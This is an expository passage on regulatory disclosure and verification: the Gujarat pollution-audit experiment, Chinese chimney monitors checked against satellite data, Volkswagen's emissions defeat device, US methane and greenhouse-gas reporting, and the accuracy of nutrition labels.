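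### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates (fine dust and droplets) from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, with 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The backchecks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

Readings can cluster just under a limit without fraud. Plants might spend just enough on filters to pass, or industry might have persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants could just meet. In either case the backchecks would have clustered there too, but they did not. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. A plant has no reason to hide a very low reading, so some of the false figures probably came from auditors who had not sampled properly and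 wrote down a number that would not attract attention.

Across the eight air and water pollutants that the researchers compared, 56 per cent of backcheck readings were within the limit, against about 85 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors therefore falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

At the plants with assigned auditors, the gap was 23 points smaller, a fall of about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued. Assigned auditors placed 39 per cent of their particulate readings in the band just under the limit, where the backchecks found 14 per cent. About three in ten plants in both groups filed no audit, so the plants that did file may not be typical. When the researchers reweighted the filers to resemble the full set of plants, the fall was 19 points, or about two-thirds.

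### The same auditor under two sets of rules

Audit firms volunteered for the new scheme, and perhaps the more honest ones were keener to join. Some firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. These firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants they were assigned than at plants that had hired them. The difference across all firms was 15 points. Honest firms joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the result. Danish taxpayers likewise reported their wages accurately but hid other income on the same return.

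The comparison also makes other explanations unlikely. If auditors had improved because the higher fee let them buy better equipment, or because they knew researchers were watching, their reports would have improved at both kinds of plant.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers compared firms, not individual inspectors, so a firm could have sent its most careful team to the plants where it expected backchecks, though that would also be a response to the new rules. The strictest version of the test, which compares each reading with its own backcheck, uses far fewer readings. It finds an effect of roughly the same size for firms working under both systems, but chance alone could produce an effect that large about one time in eight.

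### Which of the four changes did the work

The researchers applied the four changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately and because they had reason to think some would fail alone.

The higher fee alone would have been a weak incentive to report accurately. It was only 21,000 rupees above the old average price, while an auditor who had been inventing figures would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant to do the job properly. Without the fear of a backcheck, that auditor would have done best to keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. Backchecks alone would also have been weak, because plants would still have chosen their auditors and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work. If auditors had only been assigned at random, at the old price, they could not have paid for the laboratory tests.

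Each auditor made many visits, so the chance of being backchecked at least once was much higher than 20 per cent. If every visit has a separate one-in-five chance of a backcheck, an auditor who makes 15 visits has a 96 per cent chance that the colleges will check at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁵). An auditor caught with a false reading also stood to lose more than the fee for one plant. The researchers announced no penalty in the first year, but auditors could guess that the board would drop those who did badly. By checking a few dozen auditors, a regulator can therefore achieve a probability of detection that it could not afford across thousands of plants.

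The bonus for accuracy was the only change with its own starting date. When it began, reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings typically vary), while reports from the other plants stayed flat, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But more audit firms joined the scheme in the same year, and by then auditors had seen that the backchecks were real. The bonus alone also would not have covered the cost of honest work, since the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, and proper sampling cost 26,000.

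The backchecks may also have had an effect of their own. Audit firms with a recently backchecked reading became more accurate at plants that still hired their own auditors, presumably because they began to suspect that checks could happen there too.

### Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

Average pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 lower. Air pollution was 0.05 lower and the share of readings within the limit rose by 3 percentage points, but both differences could easily be chance.

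Pollution could fall without bringing plants within the law because many were so far over the limits. For biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use as they break down organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment, the average backcheck reading was 191, with a standard deviation of 203. If this pollutant fell by the average for water pollutants, 0.30 standard deviations, the drop would be about 61 milligrams per litre. That is twice the limit, but the average plant would still be at more than four times the limit.

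The reductions came almost entirely from the top fifth of the pollution range, and the board's enforcement records suggest why. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where they found one at more than ten times the limit. A truthful report was therefore much more likely to bring these penalties on a very dirty plant than on one slightly over the limit.

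The average reduction in pollution is sensitive to a handful of plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They defend the larger figure by arguing that these plants had a record of violations and also gave high readings for other pollutants. They estimate the new audit system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

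The new system also did nothing about plants that filed no audit. These plants usually claimed that the rule did not cover them, and the board could not tell from their silence whether they had anything to report. Dye described a version of this problem in company accounts. The results suggest that the plants that filed no audit under the old system included especially dirty ones.

### What the board kept

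The GPCB's leaders approved a reform in 2012. Because the audits rested on a court order, the High Court also had to agree, and the new rules took effect in January 2015. They called for random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but had no bonus for accuracy. In March 2015 the board introduced statewide software that picks the auditor, so that neither officials nor audit firms have a say, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. A board order listed in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) says that the board would allot auditors for 2020–21 in the same way.

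The board had announced that it would double-check auditors' work, but 3ie found in 2019 that officials were still only reading the reports and had sent nobody to measure again. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, stood in the way. Gujarat stopped plants from choosing their auditors but did not add the threat of rechecks that gave auditors a reason to spend the fee on sampling.

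India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits government bodies, examined the scheme in a 2022 review of air pollution control in the state. The review's chapter *Other important issues* covers the audit reports of 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Their air readings did not match those in the board's inspection reports or those from automatic monitors on the chimneys. Only six reports calculated a unit's total emissions, and five of those totals were wrong. Auditors measured noise only during the day, although the limits differ at night, and the board did not object. The public could not see any of the reports.

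These mismatches do not show that the auditors lied, because emissions vary from day to day and the CAG gives neither the size nor the direction of the mismatches. Several of the 26 were power stations, refineries and cement works, much larger than the plants in the experiment. But a working backcheck would have investigated the mismatches, and the board had few people to do it. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20 the permits it oversaw under three main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed rose by a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

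### More inspections, and a price on every kilogram

While the audit experiment was running, the same team tested a simpler remedy, having the board inspect some of the same plants more often. In a report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced on Grantome, the researchers concluded that the gains were costly because the board had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up. That fits the board's penalty records. An extra visit to a plant polluting at twice the limit produces a truthful reading, but usually not a punishment severe enough to justify buying new equipment.

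Three of the four economists, with Anant Sudarshan, later worked with the board on a scheme that does not depend on large violations. In an emissions trading scheme, the regulator fixes the total that a group of plants may emit and issues permits for that amount, which the plants can buy and sell. A plant pays for each kilogram it emits, so even one well within its old limit saves money by emitting less. J-PAL reports that in Surat the researchers randomly assigned half of 344 factories, all of which burned solid fuel and already had automatic chimney monitors, to a market for particulates. Those plants emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than those that stayed under the ordinary limits, and the board decided to extend the market to other polluted areas. The market still needs accurate readings, which now come from instruments on each plant's own chimney.

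In a third project, the pollution board in the neighbouring state of Maharashtra has rated large plants from one to five stars since 2017, based on government tests, and posted the ratings online. Pilot results suggest that a rated plant is more likely to receive a formal legal notice from the regulator, so publication may work partly by pushing officials to act on what they already know.

### Regulators with less power to punish

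The two main results of the audit experiment depend on different powers. To get truthful reports, a regulator needs control over who hires the auditors, what they earn and whether they keep their licence, and to get cleaner air and water it needs power over the plants.

The board rarely punished plants that were only slightly over the limit, so the experiment tests what happens when the power to punish is weak. Assigned auditors reported many more readings in that range than auditors hired by the plants had, so the board learned of violations it would otherwise have missed. Yet pollution hardly changed at plants outside the dirtiest fifth. Truthful reports may even be easier to get where penalties are weak, because a plant with little to fear will not pay much for a false one, but those reports will do little to reduce emissions.

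Gujarat's board was fairly tough by this standard. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits had its water or power cut off at least once. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that state boards often have to rely on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation, and that almost half of the boards' posts across the country are vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of Bihar's board, told the news site that the boards will still have to act on whatever auditors find. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that boards may impose damages for environmental harm, which could strengthen them if they have the staff to use this power.

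Other states have been slow to copy even the part of the reform that concerns auditors. An order by the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) called for plants in a middle category of pollution to pay an audit fee to the board, which would choose the auditor at random and pay them. In return, the plants would be exempt from routine inspections. This would have solved the problem of plants paying their own auditors, but it would also have removed the visits that might have caught a false audit. According to 3ie, Odisha never put the change into practice, and neither did Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied the Gujarat model. In 2019 both still relied on yearly statements in which plants certified their own compliance.

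India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 create a certified profession of environmental auditors and bar them from auditing firms with which they have financial ties. Either a government body or the plant may hire the auditor, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines from the central government. Mongabay India points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest when a plant pays for its own audit.

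## Emissions: instruments the polluter controls and measurements it does not

In Surat's permit market, each factory pays for the emissions recorded by a monitor on its own chimney. Regulators like these monitors because they leave less room for the invented figures that Gujarat's auditors used to submit. But the factory still gains from a low reading, and it usually maintains the monitor.

### What a chimney monitor can and cannot settle

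A plant in Gujarat could in principle run its filters only on the few days when an auditor visits and save the electricity for the rest of the year. A continuous emissions monitoring system measures how much of each pollutant is in the smokestack gas and records the result automatically, around the clock. If it reports every hour, it produces 8,760 readings a year.

The regulator still has to trust whoever maintains the monitor. Staff can place the probe badly, calibrate the analyser to read low, or switch the system off when emissions are high and report a breakdown. False breakdown reports are hard to punish because instruments do break down, so the regulator faces Dye's problem again.

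Large US power plants must hold a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Under part 75 of the federal air regulations, they must fill any missing hours of monitoring data with an estimate, which rises with the number of hours missed. If the monitor has worked less than 80 per cent of the time, the plant must enter the highest concentration it could emit. The rule requires the worst-case assumption that buyers in the unravelling argument make about silence of their own accord. An outage therefore costs the plant money, which gives the operator a reason to repair the monitor quickly.

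This does not help when the monitor is running but reads low. To detect the low reading, someone has to measure the same pollution with an instrument the plant does not control.

### Chinese power plants seen from a satellite

In 2007 China's environment ministry required thousands of power plants to install chimney monitors and post the hourly readings on a public website. After weeks of extreme smog in Beijing in January 2013, the government brought forward tougher limits on sulphur dioxide, which helps to form the fine particles that damage hearts and lungs. All plants had to comply by July 2014. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 50 in "key" regions, the crowded areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, and to 200 elsewhere.

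In 2018 the economists Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond published a test of the monitors, which Stauffer describes in detail in *Tracking emissions in China*. They used the readings that 256 plants in four provinces posted between November 2013 and July 2016. Reported concentrations fell by 13.9 per cent after the deadline.

They checked the readings against a NASA satellite instrument that measures sulphur dioxide in the air above a place. Because smoke from neighbouring plants mixes, they used 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. These plants had reported a much larger fall than the full sample, and the satellite data showed a fall about half as large as the one reported.

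| Plants compared | Change in the limit (mg per cubic metre) | Fall reported by monitors | Fall measured by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 isolated plants | both kinds of region | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Large isolated plants outside key regions | 400 to 200 | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Large isolated plants in key regions | 400 to 50 | 53.6% | no statistically significant change |

The two measures roughly agree where the new limit was achievable but differ where it was very hard to meet, as one would expect if some plants had doctored their readings. The researchers suggest that a plant might have fitted monitors to only some of its chimneys, or turned them off when emissions were high. Karplus calls manipulation "plausible", which seems the right word because the gap could have other causes.

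Other sources of sulphur dioxide may explain part of the gap between the chimney and satellite measurements. If an isolated plant produces only half of the sulphur dioxide within the satellite's view, and the other sources do not change, a cut of 36.8 per cent at its chimney lowers the satellite reading by 18.4 per cent, almost exactly the fall the satellite recorded. The researchers say that they accounted for other sources, including manufacturing, and that their results did not change. Background pollution would also have to be much heavier in the key regions to explain why agreement was so much worse there, which is possible because these are industrial areas.

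The instruments also measure different things. A chimney monitor measures concentration, while the satellite measures the total amount in the air. A plant that halved its concentration but burned more coal would have cut its total emissions by less than half. The key-region result also rests on a small number of plants, so a moderate real decline could have gone undetected.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. They found no jump in emissions from large polluters nearby that could have hidden a real decline. They repeated the analysis for July 2015, when no limit changed, and found no effect. Gaps in the satellite record caused by cloud made no difference either.

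Plants in key regions reported being within the limit almost all the time before the deadline, but only about half the time afterwards. This does not fit easily with fraud. Gujarat's auditors, who could write whatever they liked, put most plants just under the limit, and a Chinese plant with full control of its figures would presumably have done the same. If plants in the key regions did cheat, they did so only to a limited extent, perhaps because thousands of hourly readings are harder to fake than one figure in a report.

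Other satellite studies suggest that China's official figures have some value. de Foy, Lu and Streets (2016), in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, found that satellite trends at 18 pollution hotspots over 11 years agreed well with the government's annual inventories of nitrogen oxides. A 2017 study, *India Is Overtaking China as the World’s Largest Emitter*, compared sulphur dioxide seen from space with coal use. The ratio was similar in both countries in 2005–2007, then stayed the same in India and fell by about 80 per cent in China, so Chinese plants as a group must have cut their emissions per tonne of coal a great deal. These studies cover whole regions over many years, while Karplus and her colleagues looked at individual plants around one deadline. Emissions could have fallen nationally even if some plants reported false readings.

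The satellite data are most useful to a regulator for choosing which plants to inspect first. They cannot prove that a particular plant lied, but they can show where reported and measured figures diverge most. They are also cheap to use, because NASA publishes them. Checking the monitors matters more because others use their readings. Tang, Xue and colleagues (2020), in *Air pollution emissions from Chinese power plants*, estimated emissions from the same network, so any false readings would pass into estimates of that kind.

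### Volkswagen: a test that the car could detect

Volkswagen's instruments were accurate. The company cheated by making its cars behave differently while someone was measuring them.

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the model meets the emission limits. The manufacturer does most of the testing itself, in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds with the car on rollers. The regulations publish this sequence so that every manufacturer's results are comparable, but this also means that manufacturers can prepare for the test.

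Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. According to the violation notice that EPA sent in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. During a test the car runs on rollers, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength and the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road it turned them down, which reduced wear on the car's parts and saved fuel or exhaust-cleaning fluid.

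The tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud were meant to show Europeans that diesel cars could be clean where the rules were strict. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in the back of three diesel cars and drove them around California. They also drove one of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. In their May 2014 report, the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Both cars had passed the emissions test on rollers in a California state laboratory.

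The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit on similar roads, which makes it unlikely that the equipment or the hills caused the high readings. The engineers could not say why the Volkswagens failed.

The company kept the secret for more than a year after that. It blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars in 2015 and found that they still exceeded the limit on the road. Given these results, they and EPA made it clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation. This threat to its sales led Volkswagen to admit to the software that September.

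EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars with two-litre engines, which emitted up to 40 times the limit. Cars with larger engines brought the US total to about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide carried the software. Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the 482,000 cars had released about 37,000 tonnes of extra nitrogen oxides, enough to cause about 59 early deaths.

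In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back or repairing the two-litre cars, compensating owners and paying for cleaner transport. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each US car. If the software saved $350 a car, a firm that foresaw only those penalties would have expected to gain from cheating only if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 5 per cent. Including the 2016 settlement lowers that threshold to about 1 per cent. Volkswagen had some reason to think the chance was that low, since it sold the cars for about six years before anyone measured their emissions properly on the road.

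In this respect the official laboratory test harmed the regulator. Repeating it would have produced the same passing result, so more inspections of that kind would not have raised the probability of detection. The backchecks in Gujarat worked partly because auditors did not know which readings the colleges would repeat. In late September 2015 EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they could not predict. From September 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a test on ordinary roads with portable equipment, as well as the laboratory test.

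### Methane: a true report of the wrong number

Methane, the main part of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. It leaks from wells, tanks and pipelines, and US oil and gas companies have to report how much they release. Most estimate the amount by counting their equipment and multiplying by a standard rate from the regulations, rather than measuring it. At a standard rate of, say, 2 tonnes a year for each gas-driven valve controller, a site with 20 of them would report 40 tonnes, even if one had stuck open and was releasing 500.

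The company in this example followed the rule, and its report is correct under that rule. But it has little reason to look for the stuck valve beyond the value of the lost gas, because until it measures its emissions, it doesn't know that they exceed the formula's estimate. Disclosure theory usually takes the informed party's knowledge as given, but a rule that accepts a calculation instead of a measurement gives that party a reason to stay uninformed.

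Aircraft can also measure methane emissions. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so an instrument on a plane can detect a plume and estimate its size. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Evan Sherwin and colleagues combined nearly a million such site measurements from six US regions that produced about half of the country's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its onshore gas. On average, operators there lost 2.95 per cent of the gas they produced, about three times the rate implied by the government's national inventory. The rate ranged from 0.75 per cent in one gas-rich area to 9.63 per cent in a fast-growing oil region, where gas was a by-product. EPA compiles the inventory partly from company reports and partly from other calculations, so the comparison tests the whole method rather than the honesty of any one firm.

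In 11 of the study's 15 surveys, between 0.05 and 1.66 per cent of well sites accounted for most well-site emissions. This would explain why an average rate per valve is inaccurate, since a formula based on ordinary equipment will miss a handful of enormous leaks. James Williams and colleagues put more emphasis on smaller sources in *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* in 2025. They estimated that sites releasing less than 100 kilograms an hour, many of them too small for a typical aerial survey to detect, account for about 70 per cent of the national total. The disagreement affects the choice of check, because a few flights a year will find the largest leaks, but finding small leaks at hundreds of thousands of sites requires people or sensors on the ground.

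In 2023 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that also runs its own measurements, flew over 12 oil and gas regions that account for about 70 per cent of onshore production. It estimated that about 1.6 per cent of the gas produced was lost and that total emissions were more than four times EPA's estimate. Its loss rate is only a little over half of Sherwin's, partly because the two projects covered different regions and years. A plane measures a site for only a few seconds, often in working hours when crews are venting gas for maintenance, and researchers have to model what it missed. The exact multiple is therefore uncertain, but study after study since well before 2024 has measured more than the official figures, and I know of no reason why planes, satellites and ground crews would all err in the same direction.

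In 2022 Congress told EPA to charge large oil and gas operators for methane above a set level, starting at $900 a tonne for 2024 emissions, and to base their emissions reports on better evidence. The charge made accuracy more urgent because operators would not pay for methane that the formulas missed. EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists the resulting revision of May 2024, which was meant to close gaps in the data. Among other things, it required operators to report large single releases that the old formulas had left out. Most of the changes first apply to 2025 emissions.

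Companies expected the new method to change their figures substantially. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) draws on industry records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times, while another spoke of a rise of roughly 16 per cent in the spring of 2026. The gas producer EQT named the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. An analyst told a private trade meeting in 2023 that the rule would be a "major PR headache" because companies would have to explain to investors why previously unreported emissions were now appearing.

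### The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

These methane reports are part of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which Congress called for in a 2008 spending law. EPA began collecting data in 2010. The program covers large industrial sites, mostly those that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year or the equivalent in other gases. It also covers suppliers of fossil fuels and industrial gases, and sites that store carbon dioxide underground. About 8,200 of these sites and suppliers report each year, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). They calculate their emissions by methods set out in the regulations. EPA checks the reports for errors and inconsistencies and asks for corrections, but these checks are no substitute for measurements at the site. It publishes the data about seven or eight months after the reporting deadline.

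On 16 September 2025 EPA proposed to end most of this reporting. Of the 47 categories of reporter, 46 would stop for good. In the remaining category, oil and gas, local gas distributors would also stop for good, and everyone else would pause until the 2034 data year. No industry would have to submit data for 2025, according to an EPA fact sheet (EPA, 2025).

Oil and gas got different treatment because its reporting duty has a different origin. For most industries, the details are set by a rule that EPA wrote under its general powers and can rewrite. For the petroleum sector, Congress itself required reporting in its 2022 climate law (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). That gave the duty a firmer legal basis, but not for long. In March 2025 the president signed a resolution that struck down the rule for collecting the methane charge. In July the One Big Beautiful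 Bill Act, which also restored the old threshold for reports by payment platforms, delayed the charge itself so that it first applies to emissions in 2034. EPA's proposal would suspend the reports to match.

EPA argues that the reports cost companies money and do little good. It told Utility Dive that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment". The programme sets no emission limits, but there is some evidence that it changed what companies did. In a 2021 working paper, Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang compared US power plants that had to report with plants that did not, and found that reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 per cent. Part of this cut came from firms that owned both kinds of plant, which lowered emission rates at the plants that had to report while rates rose at their others.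 The overall effect is therefore smaller than 7 per cent, and the study covers only one industry, but the finding is hard to reconcile with "no material impact".

EPA has since postponed the deadline for 2025 reports twice. They were originally due on 31 March 2026. The proposal would have moved the date to 10 June, but a final rule in February moved it to 30 October. By February EPA had received more than 50,000 comments, and it expected to settle the rest of the proposal by July but did not. On 8 October, according to a notice on its reporting website, EPA (2026) postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, partly to give itself more time to consider the comments. It appears not to have made a final decision by early December 2026. The duty to report still exists in law, but nobody has yet had to report on 2025, the first year under most of the new methane methods.

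Many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the reporting programme while pressing it to weaken the methane rule, Santarsiero found. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told Santarsiero that oil and gas executives would always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules at all. That is probably part of the reason, but some companies also use the reports. Those that claim the federal tax credit for burying carbon dioxide, for instance, have relied on their reports to EPA as evidence that the gas stayed underground. The National Association of Manufacturers, by contrast, had asked for the delay in the reporting deadline, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. In *EPA Further Moves to Bury Climate Pollution Data*, the environmental group NRDC accused the agency of hiding pollution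 data from the public.

A reporting duty like this one is easy to abandon because nobody in government needs the figures every week. If employers stopped reporting wages, the Treasury would lose revenue within months. If factories stop reporting carbon dioxide, the loss is spread thinly among researchers, investors, state officials and people who live nearby, as the benefits of disclosure usually are. The methane charge would have given the government a financial stake in the figures, but it was a working rule for less than a year. A duty can also stop working without being repealed. Each postponement has let companies put off the work, and a later government cannot easily recover a year of missing data.

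Outside measurement can make up for some of this, but it also depends on money and luck. The Environmental Defense Fund launched its own satellite, MethaneSAT, in March 2024 to measure methane from oil and gas fields around the world, and lost contact with it in June 2025. Even a working satellite could not easily replace the reports, because it measures large plumes and regional totals far better than the output of one boiler. Outside measurements are also more effective when they can be compared with an official figure. The road tests in California embarrassed Volkswagen because the company had certified the same cars as clean, and its later guilty plea covered, in part, its false statements to regulators. If a company has reported nothing, outside measurements can show that it pollutes but not that it filed a false report.

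## Nutrition labels and what sellers left out

A food label is much easier to check than a report on a factory's emissions, since anyone can buy a jar and send it to a laboratory. Even so, US food makers could for decades legally leave the fat content off most packages. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 ended that choice, effective 8 May 1994 according to Williams, Marlow and Archer in *Retrospective Analysis of the Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act*. Researchers can therefore study what sellers disclosed when labeling was voluntary and how their sales changed when it became mandatory.

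### Salad dressing before and after the law

In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) used nutrition labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after disclosure became mandatory. Salad dressing is a good test of unravelling because its fat content varies a great deal, printing the number costs little, and a laboratory can confirm it.

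Before nutrition labels became compulsory, every low-fat dressing carried one, but most higher-fat dressings did not. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, so unravelling had started but stopped well short of the fattiest ones. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once labels were required.

Mathios concluded that voluntary disclosure is an important market mechanism, but that a mandatory label can still change what people buy. Dranove and Jin emphasize the second point and cite the study as evidence that unravelling can fail even where disclosure is cheap and credible.

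An older rule makes the first half a little less impressive. Since 1973 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most packaged food, had required a nutrition label on any food sold with a nutrition claim, according to FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998). A company that wanted to advertise its dressing as low in fat therefore had to print the label. It may have done so just to make the claim, without considering what shoppers would infer from a missing label.

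The fall in sales also does not prove that shoppers had been naive. Suppose four unlabelled dressings contain 6, 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly expect an unlabelled bottle to contain 12 grams on average. When the labels appear, shoppers learn that the 18-gram dressing has 6 grams more than they had assumed, and some stop buying it, even though they were right about the average. This example does not explain why the maker of the 6-gram dressing had kept quiet and lost customers as a result. Perhaps testing and new labels cost more than the extra sales were worth, or perhaps the company thought few shoppers would notice.

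Cost cannot be the whole explanation in every market. Dranove and Jin describe American health insurers called health maintenance organisations, only about half of which volunteered their quality scores through a national accrediting body. Some had already reported their scores to the body but told it not to publish them under their names. Insurers that allowed publication scored better on average, but the two groups' scores overlapped, so a customer who assumed the worst of every silent insurer would have been wrong about some of them.

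### An experiment on silence

It is hard to tell from sales data whether sellers leave out information because buyers are gullible, labels are costly or competitors are wary. A laboratory experiment can separate these explanations because the experimenter decides which of them apply. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in pairs. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or leave the message blank. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for an accurate guess, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

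These rules meet every condition for unravelling, except that the receiver may not be suspicious enough. Dye's problem does not arise, because the receiver knows that the sender has seen a number.

Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of blank messages and guessed too high. The researchers also asked both sides what they expected of each other. Senders who expected high guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average.

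A sender with a 2 should leave the message blank only if the receiver is likely to guess more than 2. If receivers ignore the silence and guess 3, the average of all five numbers, senders holding 1 or 2 do best to stay silent. The true average behind a blank message is then 1.5, half the receivers' guess. If receivers learn to guess 1.5, senders holding a 2 start to show it, and after that a blank message always means 1. Unravelling therefore depends on receivers drawing the right conclusion from silence, and the senders' silence was a sensible response to receivers who did not.

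The receivers' mistake was most evident when they had no repeated feedback on their guesses, and shoppers get almost none. Someone who bought an unlabelled bottle of salad dressing in 1990 never found out how much fat was in it, and so had no chance to learn that unlabelled bottles tended to be fatty. The shopper also had a harder task than the receiver in the laboratory, who had only a single blank message to think about. But the sums at stake in a laboratory game are small, and a person choosing a house or a surgeon would presumably think harder about what the other side had left out.

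Many shoppers do not read nutrition labels. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, cite a US Department of Agriculture survey in which use of most parts of the label declined between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, with the largest decline among adults under 30. Shoppers who rarely look at the fat content are unlikely to notice when a seller leaves it out.

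### What keeps a printed number honest

Anyone could already have tested an unlabelled salad dressing before 1994. Testing does not make a seller state a number, but it makes stating a false number risky once the law requires one on every package.

FDA inspectors take one package from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases in the same lot, and a laboratory blends the 12 and tests them as one sample, so that a single unusual package does not put the maker in violation. The allowed difference between the result and the label depends on whether a seller would gain by overstating or understating the nutrient.

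| Nutrient | What the laboratory must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calories, sugars, total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol, sodium | No more than 120% of the label | Label: 6 g of fat; limit: 7.2 g |
| Vitamins, minerals, protein and fibre that the maker adds | At least 100% of the label | Label: 6 mg of vitamin C; minimum: 6 mg |
| The same nutrients where they occur naturally | At least 80% of the label | Label: 6 mg of vitamin C; minimum: 4.8 mg |

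Because food varies, FDA allows a food to contain up to 20 per cent more fat than its label states, and it usually accepts reasonable errors in the other direction. A maker can try to exploit this margin, since a dressing with 12 grams of fat per serving complies if its label states 10 grams. But batches differ, and a maker whose average sat exactly on the limit would fail about half of its tests, so a careful company can safely understate fat by less than the rule suggests.

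FDA recommends laboratory analysis for the values on a nutrition label, but companies may choose another method, such as calculating them from a recipe. FDA judges the label by what is in the package, so a food company that relies on a poor formula bears the risk of being wrong, unlike an oil company that calculates its methane emissions by the official method.

Food labels are easier to check than emissions from factories and cars. An inspector can buy a jar without the company's permission, and the company does not know which jar the inspector will buy. Volkswagen's software could recognise an emissions test, but a dressing contains the same amount of fat in the laboratory as on the shelf. One test also covers many labels because the maker prints the same one on every bottle, whereas a tax auditor who finds one false return learns little about the next filer's.

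Competitors and customers can run the same tests and go to court. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed the pomegranate juice seller POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a juice drink. The label featured pomegranate and blueberry, but the drink contained 0.3 per cent pomegranate juice and 0.2 per cent blueberry juice. A jury later found for Coca-Cola. Some courts have dismissed customers' suits over nutrient values because the plaintiffs had not followed FDA's 12-package method.

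These outside checks matter because official ones are limited. An FDA compliance programme directs field staff to collect foods and have them analysed against their labels. But GAO concluded in 2008 that the agency's oversight had not kept pace with the number of food companies, and that the agency had little assurance that companies were obeying the labelling rules.

Independent tests have nonetheless found that labels are roughly right. Jumpertz and colleagues (2013), in *Food Label Accuracy of Common Snack Foods*, tested 24 popular snacks and found a median of 4.3 per cent more calories than the label stated. Urban and colleagues (2010), in *The Accuracy of Stated Energy Contents of Reduced-Energy, Commercially Prepared Foods*, found an average of 8 per cent more in ten frozen supermarket meals and 18 per cent more in 29 restaurant dishes. The samples are small, and the errors favour sellers.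 But the average errors for packaged food are well inside the legal margin and far smaller than those of Gujarat's auditors. The gap may be larger for restaurants partly because the law exempted food eaten away from home from mandatory labelling.

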